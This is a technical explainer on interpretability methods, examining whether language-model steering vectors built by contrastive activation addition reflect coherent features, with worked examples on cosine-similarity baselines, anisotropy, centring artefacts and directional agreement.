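# Testing whether a steering vector captures a coherent feature: cosine-similarity and nearest-neighbour checks

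## Steering vectors and the claim to be tested

A steering vector is a list of numbers, representing a fixed direction, that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model generates text. This shifts the model's behaviour, for instance towards refusing requests or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Steering is popular largely because it requires little computation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If adding a certain vector makes a model refuse, researchers may infer that the vector is the model's representation of refusal and treat it as a finding about how the model works.

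That further statement is the coherent-feature claim, and a successful steering experiment does not establish it. Researchers often try to support it with geometric evidence, by measuring whether vectors point the same way or which internal states lie close together. How much those measurements can show depends on exactly what the claim asserts, and stating it precisely requires a few definitions.

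### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, which add information from the surrounding text. After the last layer, it converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. It may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. One can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

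A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It computes an output and adds it to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If $e$ is the token's initial list and $o_j$ the output of layer $j$, the hidden state after layer $l$ is

$$h_l = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_l.$$

Anything added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector inserted at layer 13 remains available to every later layer. The stream's individual coordinates have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. This is one reason work on steering focuses on directions rather than single coordinates.

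### Contrastive activation addition

The most widely studied recipe for a steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They start from multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), one question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Each question yields two prompts, identical except that one ends with the letter of the matching answer and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The researcher runs the model on both and records the hidden state at the answer letter, at a fixed layer. Call the two hidden states $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for question $i$. Their difference, $a_i^+ - a_i^-$, is the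 activation difference of that example, and the steering vector is the mean over all $N$ examples:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right).$$

To steer, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \lambda v$ at the same layer, for every token after the prompt. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative value steers away from the behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.45 with $\lambda = -1$. For sycophancy, the average probability fell whether the vector was added or subtracted, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 and 0.56 respectively.

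Panickssery and colleagues give an intuitive reason for the pairing: since the two prompts differ only in the answer, subtraction should isolate the behaviour and cancel confounding variables. Subtraction does cancel anything that is the same in both members of a pair, such as the topic of the question. Averaging over pairs tends to cancel anything that differs within pairs but in no consistent direction. For example, the difference between the letters "A" and "B" drops out of the mean if the matching answer is "A" in half the pairs, but the vector would contain all of it if the matching answer were always "A". A property that accompanies the target behaviour in every pair therefore survives both steps. If each activation difference is $b + c + n_i$, where $b$ comes from the behaviour, $c$ from the accompanying property and $n_i$ is noise, the mean tends to $b + c$, and more data of the same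 kind will not separate the two.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, balanced the letters in this way and still reported that steering effects vary greatly between datasets and between individual examples.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states, with distance along a direction corresponding to the strength of the feature. The strong version covers all features, and the weak version covers some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists clear counterexamples to the strong version: language models that place the days of the week on a circle, and recurrent networks that store token position in concentric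 shells. A failed feature cannot refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the feature was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a specified model, layer and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Finding a direction for sentiment in one model therefore does not justify assuming that layer 13 of another model has a direction for politeness.

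### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $w$ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths. The $k$ nearest neighbours of a point are the $k$ other points in a set that lie closest to it, where "closest" must be defined as either highest cosine similarity or smallest straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The following example uses the vector $q = (3, 4)$ and four others.

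| Vector | Cosine with $q$ | Distance from $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $r = (6, 8)$ | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| $s = (4, 3)$ | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| $t = (0, 5)$ | 0.80 | 3.16 |
| $u = (-4, 3)$ | 0.00 | 7.07 |

With $k = 2$, the nearest neighbours of $q$ are $r$ and $s$ by cosine but $s$ and $t$ by distance. The vector $r$ points in the same direction as $q$ but is twice as long, so it ranks first by cosine and third by distance. A statement about neighbours means little without the measure, the value of $k$ and the set of candidates.

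A deeper problem with the cosine is that it can change while the model's output probabilities stay the same, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show for the final layer in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Those probabilities depend on dot products between the final hidden state and a vector for each word in the vocabulary. Stretching the space of hidden states and applying the inverse stretch to the word vectors leaves every probability unchanged, but unlike a rotation, a stretch can change the cosines. In the example, multiplying the first coordinate by ten turns $q$ and $u$, which were at right angles, into $(30, 4)$ and $(-40, 3)$, with a cosine of −0.98. Training fixes the probabilities, so by itself it does not single out one of these geometries as correct. Park and colleagues therefore choose a different inner product (the rule that defines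 lengths and angles), under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Panickssery and colleagues use the ordinary cosine, which is still a useful description of the hidden states as the model stores them, but does not guarantee that angle equals difference in meaning.

### Four parts of the coherent-feature claim

If a steering vector corresponds to one coherent feature that the model represents, it should be repeatable, shared across examples, specific to its concept, and used by the model in its own computation. A vector can have some of these properties without the others, though people tend to assert them together.

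A steering vector is repeatable if computing it from new examples of the same behaviour gives nearly the same direction. A vector computed from few examples may not be repeatable, simply because the noise in the activation differences has not averaged out.

For a steering vector to be shared, each example's activation difference should point roughly along it. Averaging the differences doesn't guarantee this, because any set of differences has a mean, even if they have nothing in common. Suppose half the examples give $(2, 0)$ and the other half $(0, 2)$. The mean is $(1, 1)$, and a large new sample will give very nearly the same vector. Yet no example points along it. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with the mean, and the two groups are at right angles to each other, so the vector is a mixture of two things in fixed proportions. Requiring the individual differences to align is close to what Park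 and colleagues call the subspace reading of linear representation, in which "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" lie along one line. Alignment also matters in practice. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) conclude that steering is unreliable where a behaviour has no coherent direction.

A specific steering vector represents the concept it is named for and little else, so adding it changes that concept and leaves unrelated ones unchanged. Concepts are often entangled, however. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites earlier work in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse harmful requests less often. A researcher's label may also differ from the way the model represents the information. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a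 small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, but classifiers for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

Researchers can also assess specificity from the steered model's outputs. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a second language model to read steered answers to many different instructions and name the most prominent concept that steering introduced. The more similar these concepts are, the purer the vector is considered. This measures how uniform the effect is, not whether it matches the researcher's label for the vector, though the named concepts may well reveal that the label is wrong.

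The remaining question is whether the model uses the feature. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, since a feature can be readable from the hidden states even if nothing later in the model depends on it. They count a representation as used when intervening on it produces the corresponding change in output, so successful steering is already decent evidence of use. The coherent-feature claim is somewhat stronger, because it requires the direction to have this effect in ordinary, unsteered text too. A large added vector may cause responses in later layers that natural variation along the same direction never causes. Distinguishing these cases requires causal controls, such as adding random vectors of the same length or removing the direction from unsteered hidden states.

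### A politeness vector that encodes length

Successful steering establishes little of this, as an invented example shows. A team writes 200 customer questions, each with a polite and a curt reply as its two options, and builds a CAA vector for politeness. When they add the vector, human raters' politeness scores for the model's replies to new customers rise from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale. The team reports a politeness direction, but the polite replies in the data were nearly always the longer ones, and the vector actually encodes answer length. Longer answers have room for a greeting, thanks and an offer of further help, which the raters reward.

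The team built the vector only once, which doesn't show whether it is repeatable. A different set of 200 questions might have given a different direction, which might have raised the ratings just as well.

We also can't tell from the ratings whether the examples share the direction. For example, 30 of the polite replies might be very long and produce activation differences ten times as large as those from the other 170. Those 30 would then supply nearly two thirds of the total length that goes into the mean (300 of 470 units) and would largely determine the vector.

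The vector is not specific to politeness, by construction, yet the experiment still succeeded. The team would have noticed the problem if they had included short polite replies and long rude ones, because the polite replies would then have been the shorter ones.

Even after someone corrects the label to "length", it remains unclear whether the model itself uses the vector's direction. The vector might work by making the end-of-reply token less probable, while the model normally controls reply length through some other mechanism.

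Suppose that length differs in every pair and that the model represents it cleanly. If the team now runs geometric checks, new pairs of the same kind will reproduce the vector, the activation differences will agree with one another, and the cosines will be high. These results would be sound evidence that the vector is repeatable and shared across the pairs. They would not show that "politeness" is the right label for it, because cosines are computed from the vectors alone and the agreement could also come from the difference in length.

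The same problem occurs in real experiments. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model must say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, the model almost always output "contradiction" when it succeeded and "entailment" when it failed. A vector built from successes minus failures should therefore capture a preference for one label, whether or not it also captures something about reasoning. Extracting the vector by principal component analysis instead did not help, as accuracy on the entailment items fell to 44.2% with that vector.

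*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a stranger case from Gemma-3-4B-PT, a small Google model. A fixed vector, built to favour correct answers on two question sets, favoured the correct answer only when the model already gave it more probability than the wrong one, and otherwise favoured the wrong answer. On those questions, "raises the more probable answer" describes the vector better than "correctness" does. A test set on which the model was mostly right to begin with would have hidden the difference.

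## What counts as a high cosine similarity

A cosine of 0.3 between two steering vectors can be strong evidence that they share something, or no evidence at all, depending on the chance level, the value a measure takes when the structure it should detect is absent. The chance level for a cosine is not always very close to zero, because the vectors researchers compute from hidden states often have parts in common for reasons unrelated to any concept. Hidden states differ in this way from random directions, which are almost exactly at right angles in a space of thousands of dimensions.

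### Random directions

Take two vectors with independent, completely random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. Turning the whole space does not change a cosine, so one can turn it until the first vector lies along the first axis. If the second vector has length 1, the cosine is then just its first coordinate. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages 0. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The standard deviation of the cosine, or its spread, is therefore

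$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Llama 3.1 8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the cosine similarity of random pairs has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. About 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero, between −0.047 and 0.047. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this range as a significance test. The formula is accurate when its assumptions hold. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) reports a variance of 1/310, close to the theoretical 1/300, for 10,000 random pairs of 300-dimensional word vectors transformed so that their coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

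A researcher who picks the most similar pair from a large set needs a higher threshold. A set of 100 random vectors contains 4,950 pairs, and the largest cosine among them will typically be about 3.7 standard deviations above zero, or 0.06 for $d$ = 4,096. Almost any cosine reported in work on steering is still significant by this standard; for example, a value of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero.

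### Effective dimension

This standard is too lenient for real hidden states, which vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose that $u$ and $w$ are independent vectors with mean zero, and choose the axes so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. The dot product is the sum of the terms $u_i w_i$. Each term averages zero and has variance $\lambda_i^2$, so the dot product has variance $\sum \lambda_i^2$. The squared length of each vector averages $\sum \lambda_i$. If the lengths do not vary much, dividing by them gives

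$$\text{variance of the cosine} \approx \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}.$$

The inverse of this fraction is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses to count how many directions the residual stream occupies at each layer:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $d$ if all directions have the same variance and 1 if only one direction varies. If 50 directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, it is 50. It is thus an effective dimension, and the spread of the cosine is about one over its square root. For an effective dimension of 50, the spread is 0.14, whatever the number of coordinates. The cosine of 0.3 that was 19 spreads from zero is now only about two spreads from zero.

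A single high-variance direction can greatly lower the effective dimension. Suppose one direction has variance 1,000 and each of the other 4,095 has variance 1. The first holds only a fifth of the total variance, but the participation ratio falls from 4,096 to 26. The formula then gives a spread of 0.20, although the true figure is closer to 0.16 because the vectors' lengths also vary.

A small sample also makes the estimate too low. After centring, $N$ vectors span at most $N-1$ directions, so a team with 50 activation differences will find a participation ratio below 50 even if the true value is in the thousands. The resulting threshold would be too strict.

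One can measure the spread directly instead of calculating it from the formula. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied whether each layer partly cancels the output of the layer before it. They counted a cosine below −0.1 between the outputs of two adjacent layers as a correction. For random directions in Llama 3.1 8B, that threshold is about six spreads from zero. They then compared the outputs of adjacent layers on different tokens, where one layer could not be responding to the other, and found an average cosine of −0.004 with a spread of 0.033. With this measured spread, −0.1 is only three spreads from zero, and the effective dimension is roughly 940.

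The figure of 0.033 describes layer outputs on varied text, so it does not apply to steering vectors. Activation differences come from much narrower data, often with every prompt ending in an answer letter, so I expect their effective dimension to be lower. The same method still works if a researcher compares steering vectors for unrelated behaviours at the same layer and uses the spread of those cosines in place of 0.033.

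### Anisotropy

So far the vectors have had a mean of zero, but hidden states usually don't. Suppose each hidden state is a common mean $\mu$ plus an independent deviation, and let $T$ be the total variance of the deviations. The dot product of two hidden states then averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and the squared length of each averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + T$, so

$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + T}.$$

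If the mean hidden state is three times as long as a typical deviation from it, two unrelated hidden states will have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. This tendency to share a common direction is called anisotropy. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the participation ratio does not detect anisotropy when computed on centred data, because centring removes the mean and leaves only the spread around it.

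Anisotropy is severe in recent models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, drew 5,000 random pairs of hidden states at each layer of 21 models, including the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models released in 2025. In every model the average cosine exceeded 0.85 somewhere near the middle of the network. It typically rose quickly in the first layers, stayed high for most of the network and dropped sharply in the last two layers. They also counted the principal components (uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance) needed to cover 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two.

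| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components for 98% of variance | Size of hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 2,048 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same average cosine but very different geometries. In OPT, the deviations from the mean fill most of the space, so subtracting the mean should bring the cosines of unrelated hidden states close to zero. In Qwen3, subtracting the mean leaves vectors that lie almost entirely in a plane. If two components hold 98% of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed about 2.1, which implies that the cosines of unrelated states have a spread of about 0.7. The formula is crude for so few dimensions, particularly if a few extreme tokens supply most of the variance, but a cosine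 of 0.7 between two centred hidden states at that layer would be weak evidence that they are related.

For this reason, some researchers do not accept the average cosine as a measure of how evenly hidden states are spread through the space. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) describes an alternative, IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread across dimensions and equals 1 when the spread is even. Reporting both an average cosine and an effective dimension would give readers most of the information they need.

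Anisotropy also affects token embeddings, the vectors that a model stores for its vocabulary. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that, among six large models, anisotropy in the token embeddings of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as strong as in those of the next most anisotropic model. This is only weak evidence about the hidden states of later layers, but it suggests that a chance level measured in one model may not apply to another.

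Earlier work attributed anisotropy to rare tokens, which training pushes away from the other tokens in a consistent direction. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argued that rare tokens cannot fully explain it, because models that read and predict single characters or bytes are also anisotropic, as are speech models and several vision models. They suggest that anisotropy comes from attention, the operation that sets how much each token draws on the others. Attention takes dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, and large dot products let it concentrate on a few tokens. In checkpoints saved while training a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more concentrated.

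This is a plausible mechanism, but "inherent" is too strong. One of their vision transformers, MiT, showed almost no anisotropy, and they could follow queries and keys through training in only one model. Anisotropy can also occur without attention. Mamba, a language model architecture without attention, summarises a text in a running state, and *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between the final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics. Averaging the same model's outputs over each sentence gave 0.45, so the chance level depends on which vectors one compares, even within one model.

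A highly anisotropic model can still perform well. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic models that Holmström and colleagues tested, and they were also the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages.

### Dominant coordinates

In some models, the common direction is little more than one or two coordinates with very large values. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this by splitting the cosine into a sum with one term per coordinate,

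$$\cos(u,w) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i w_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert},$$

and averaging each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They studied four older models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet), all with 768 coordinates. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99% or more of the average cosine. In its last layer, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

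The dominant coordinates are large and vary a lot, so they determine which pairs look similar. A large, constant coordinate would raise every cosine but leave their ranking more or less intact. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the most dominant coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the cosines on the remaining 767 explained only 3% of the variance in the original cosines. The figure for BERT's layer 11 was 5%. For GPT-2's last layer, it was 82% after they deleted one coordinate and 23% after they deleted three.

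Two hidden states can have a high cosine similarity because of dominant coordinates that barely affect the model's predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting these coordinates to zero hardly changed the predicted probabilities. The mismatch between their influence on cosine similarity and their influence on predictions was smaller in BERT. The coordinates responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

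An invented example shows how this works and what one can do about it. Suppose hidden states have 101 coordinates. Over a large sample, 100 of them have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last has mean 40 and standard deviation 8. Take two hidden states whose 100 ordinary coordinates are exactly at right angles, each with a squared length of 100. If the large coordinate is 48 in both, the cosine is

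$$\frac{48 \times 48 + 0}{48^2 + 100} = \frac{2304}{2404} = 0.96.$$

Centring subtracts its sample mean from each coordinate, which turns 48 into 8. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns 8 into 1. The table also includes a pair of hidden states whose large coordinate is 48 in one and 32 in the other.

| Cosine computed on | Large coordinate 48 and 48 | Large coordinate 48 and 32 |
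|---|---|---|
| the 100 ordinary coordinates | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| all coordinates, unchanged | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| all coordinates, centred | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| all coordinates, standardised | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Centring removes the constant offset, so the average cosine similarity over many pairs is about zero. The large coordinate still determines whether a given pair looks similar or opposed, and only standardising gives it the same weight as the other 100 coordinates.

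Timkey and van Schijndel observed the same thing when they compared cosines with human judgements of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped substantially in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary most. Standardising worked best overall and improved agreement with the human judgements everywhere except in the early layers of BERT.

Standardising also has drawbacks. It magnifies coordinates that barely vary, which may be mostly noise, and it makes the result depend on the sample used to compute the means and standard deviations. That sample should match the hidden states under study, including in token position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, for example, two tokens at the start of a text had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

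A high cosine similarity is more informative between activation differences than between raw hidden states, because the subtraction $a_i^+ - a_i^-$ cancels any mean that both members of a pair share. An average cosine of 0.95 would be remarkable for activation differences, though it may be ordinary for raw hidden states. But the subtraction does not remove coordinates with high variance, so these can still dominate the cosine.

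### Shared references and centring

Two vectors can also have a high cosine because the researcher subtracted the same thing from both. Suppose a team builds an "angry" vector and a "formal" vector by subtracting the same neutral hidden state $C$ from an angry one, $A$, and a formal one, $B$. Suppose also that the three are in fact unrelated, meaning independent with mean zero and the same average squared length $s$. Expanding the dot product gives

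$$(A-C)\cdot(B-C) = A\cdot B - A\cdot C - C\cdot B + C\cdot C.$$

The first three terms average zero and the last averages $s$. Each of the two differences has an average squared length of $2s$, so the expected cosine is about $s/2s$, or 0.5. In a space with a high effective dimension, the actual cosine will be near 0.5 almost every time. Anisotropy doesn't change this, because a mean common to $A$, $B$ and $C$ cancels in both subtractions.

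For random directions with $d$ = 4,096, a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero. The team might well conclude that anger and formality share a representation, when the vectors share only "not neutral". The cosine can also be negative. "Formal minus neutral" and "neutral minus casual" contain $C$ with opposite signs, so their expected cosine is −0.5.

When the average squared lengths differ, say $a$, $b$ and $c$, the expected cosine is roughly

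$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{(a+c)(b+c)}}.$$

The effect shrinks as $c$ becomes small compared with $a$ and $b$. If $C$ is the average of nine independent neutral hidden states while $A$ and $B$ are single ones, the cosine falls to 0.1. Using a separate set of neutral prompts for each vector removes the shared noise. Neither remedy helps with a trait that all the neutral prompts share, such as being short, so a researcher would have to vary that trait across the neutral prompts.

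Centring a small set of vectors has the opposite effect. Suppose a researcher computes one vector for each of $k$ emotions and subtracts the mean of all $k$. The results $v_1, \dots, v_k$ add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well:

$$0 = \sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\cdot v_j.$$

If every $v_i$ has length 1, the first sum is $k$. The second has $k(k-1)$ terms, so those terms must average

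$$-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

Subtracting the mean from a set of n vectors makes their average pairwise cosine −1/(n − 1) if the centred vectors have equal lengths. If the lengths differ, centring constrains the dot products rather than the cosines, but the average cosine is usually close to the same value. That value is −1 for two vectors, −0.25 for five and −0.11 for ten. Two centred vectors are always exactly opposite, whatever they represent, and a cosine of −0.25 between "joy" and "sadness" in a centred set of five does not show that the model treats them as opposites.

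Five unrelated vectors that share a reference show both effects. Their average cosine is about 0.5 before centring. Centring removes $C$, which every vector contains equally, and the average falls to −0.25. The model and prompts are the same in both cases, and neither number measures how the five concepts relate.

Centring would be particularly damaging for activation differences from a single behaviour, because their mean is the steering vector. Subtracting it removes the shared direction that the researcher is looking for and forces the average cosine towards $-1/(N-1)$. Researchers can still divide each coordinate of the differences by its standard deviation without subtracting the mean first.

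### Dependence on coordinates

Standardising changes cosines by stretching some coordinates and shrinking others. But it is unclear why anyone should trust the original scales, since Park and colleagues showed that the model's output probabilities do not determine them.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied an extreme case in a linear recommender system, which gives each user and each item a vector and predicts interest from their dot product. Under one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate of every item vector by any nonzero number and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by that number gives an equally good solution with identical predictions. In the version with as many coordinates as items, one choice of scales makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, while another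 gives the same items quite different similarities.

A second training objective, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, determines the scales. Steck and colleagues do not settle whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect the same problem or a worse one in deep networks, where layers may have different penalties, but they did not test this.

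I think this is a reason to use the cosine cautiously rather than abandon it. A trained language model has one definite set of hidden states, so anyone can reproduce its cosines. But we can't assume that a coordinate with a large scale matters more to the model, because the experiments on dominant coordinates show that sometimes it does not.

Park and colleagues' alternative is to take the scales from the model's outputs. Each word in the vocabulary has a vector $g$, and adding a direction $u$ to the final hidden state changes that word's score by $g\cdot u$. If $M$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, the inner product of two directions in the space of hidden states becomes

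$$\langle u, w\rangle = u^{\top} M w.$$

This is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the score changes that $u$ causes and those that $w$ causes. The cosine is their correlation, so two directions are similar if they raise and lower the same words. Stretching the hidden states and inversely stretching the word vectors leaves this correlation unchanged. In the earlier example, a tenfold stretch changed the ordinary cosine of two perpendicular vectors from 0 to −0.98. If $M$ was the identity matrix before the stretch, it becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 1/100 and 1, and the new inner product of $(30, 4)$ and $(-40, 3)$ is still $-1200/100 + 12 = 0$.

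This measure has a clear meaning at the final layer, where the hidden state directly determines the word scores. But researchers usually add steering vectors much earlier, and the layers in between can transform two directions in very different ways. The measure also gives every word in the vocabulary the same weight, including words that would never occur in the context. For vectors from middle layers, the practical approach is to report both the ordinary cosine and a standardised one, and to be suspicious of any conclusion that holds for only one.

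### Length

All these versions of the cosine ignore length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested how much information this loses in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the hidden states, from those states scaled to length 1, and from the lengths alone. Removing length made almost no difference, and classifiers given only the lengths performed near chance, so the cosine discards very little that is needed to recognise these concepts.

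Length matters more during steering. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each hidden state until its cosine with the steering vector reached a chosen target, then multiplied its length by a fixed factor. At a target of 0.7, making the hidden states 20% longer reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores for the target concept by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The longer and shorter hidden states pointed in exactly the same directions, so their cosines with the steering vector were identical despite the difference in perplexity.

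Ordinary steering adds a vector $\lambda v$ to a hidden state, which changes both its direction and its length. If the hidden state is at right angles to $v$ and as long as $\lambda v$, the steered hidden state has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $v$. If the hidden state is twice as long as $\lambda v$, the similarity is only 0.45. The same vector therefore rotates some tokens' hidden states further than others. The rotation is probably more uneven in Gemma models, where Aparin and Gaintseva found that hidden-state lengths vary much more than in Llama or Qwen.

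The steering experiments covered only one layer per model, about three quarters of the way through, so the size of the effect may differ at other layers. But cosine similarity ignores length in any comparison of steering vectors, so two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 can have very different effects at the same multiplier if one is three times as long as the other. Researchers who report a cosine should also report both vectors' lengths, relative to the typical length of a hidden state at that layer.

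## Agreement among the differences from single examples

Directional agreement uses cosine similarity to measure how much a steering vector is shared across examples. Researchers use two versions, which give quite different numbers for the same data.

### Two measures of directional agreement

Write $\delta_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$ for the activation difference of example $i$. One measure compares the examples with each other, by averaging the cosine over all pairs of different examples:

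$$c = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\delta_i, \delta_j).$$

The other compares each example with the steering vector $v$:

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(\delta_i, v).$$

The two are closely related. Suppose every difference has length 1, so that dot products between differences are cosines. Since $v$ is the mean of the differences, the average of $\delta_i\cdot v$ is $v\cdot v$, and dividing by the length of $v$ gives $m = \lVert v\rVert$. Expanding the squared length of $v$ gives

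$$\lVert v\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\delta_i\cdot\delta_j\Big) = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,c,$$

and therefore

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,c}.$$

*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) derived the same relation for differences between word vectors. With many examples, the cosine with the steering vector, $m$, is close to the square root of the pairwise cosine, $\sqrt{c}$, so a pairwise cosine of 0.04 corresponds to a cosine of 0.2 with the steering vector, and 0.25 corresponds to 0.5. Comparing two papers therefore requires knowing which measure each one reports.

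The $1/N$ term is a trap. It arises because the steering vector contains the example being compared with it. If the differences have nothing in common and $c$ is 0, $m$ is still $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.32 for 10 examples, 0.14 for 50 and 0.06 for 250. The remedy is to leave the tested example out and compare it with the mean of the other $N-1$. If every pair of examples has the same cosine $c$, the result is

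$$m_{\text{out}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1} + \frac{N-2}{N-1}\,c}},$$

which is 0 when $c$ is 0.

| Pairwise cosine $c$ | Examples $N$ | $m$, example included | $m$, example left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 250 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 10 examples, including the tested difference in the mean makes unrelated differences look about as coherent as differences with a real pairwise cosine of 0.04. Leaving it out gives values somewhat below $\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the pairwise cosine, because the mean of the other nine is noisy. Measuring the pairwise cosine directly avoids both problems.

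The formulas assume that the differences have equal lengths, but CAA averages the raw differences, so longer ones get more weight. Braun plotted the lengths for 36 datasets and found that each had a single bell-shaped distribution, narrow relative to its mean, so the formulas should be nearly right for such data. They would fail for the politeness vector described earlier. There, 30 very long replies dominated the mean, so those 30 would agree well with the vector, but the other 170 might not.

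### Signal and noise

Suppose each activation difference is a component $\mu$ that is the same in every example, plus independent noise with mean zero and average squared length $\sigma^2$. The calculation used earlier for anisotropy, applied to differences instead of raw hidden states, then gives

$$c \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

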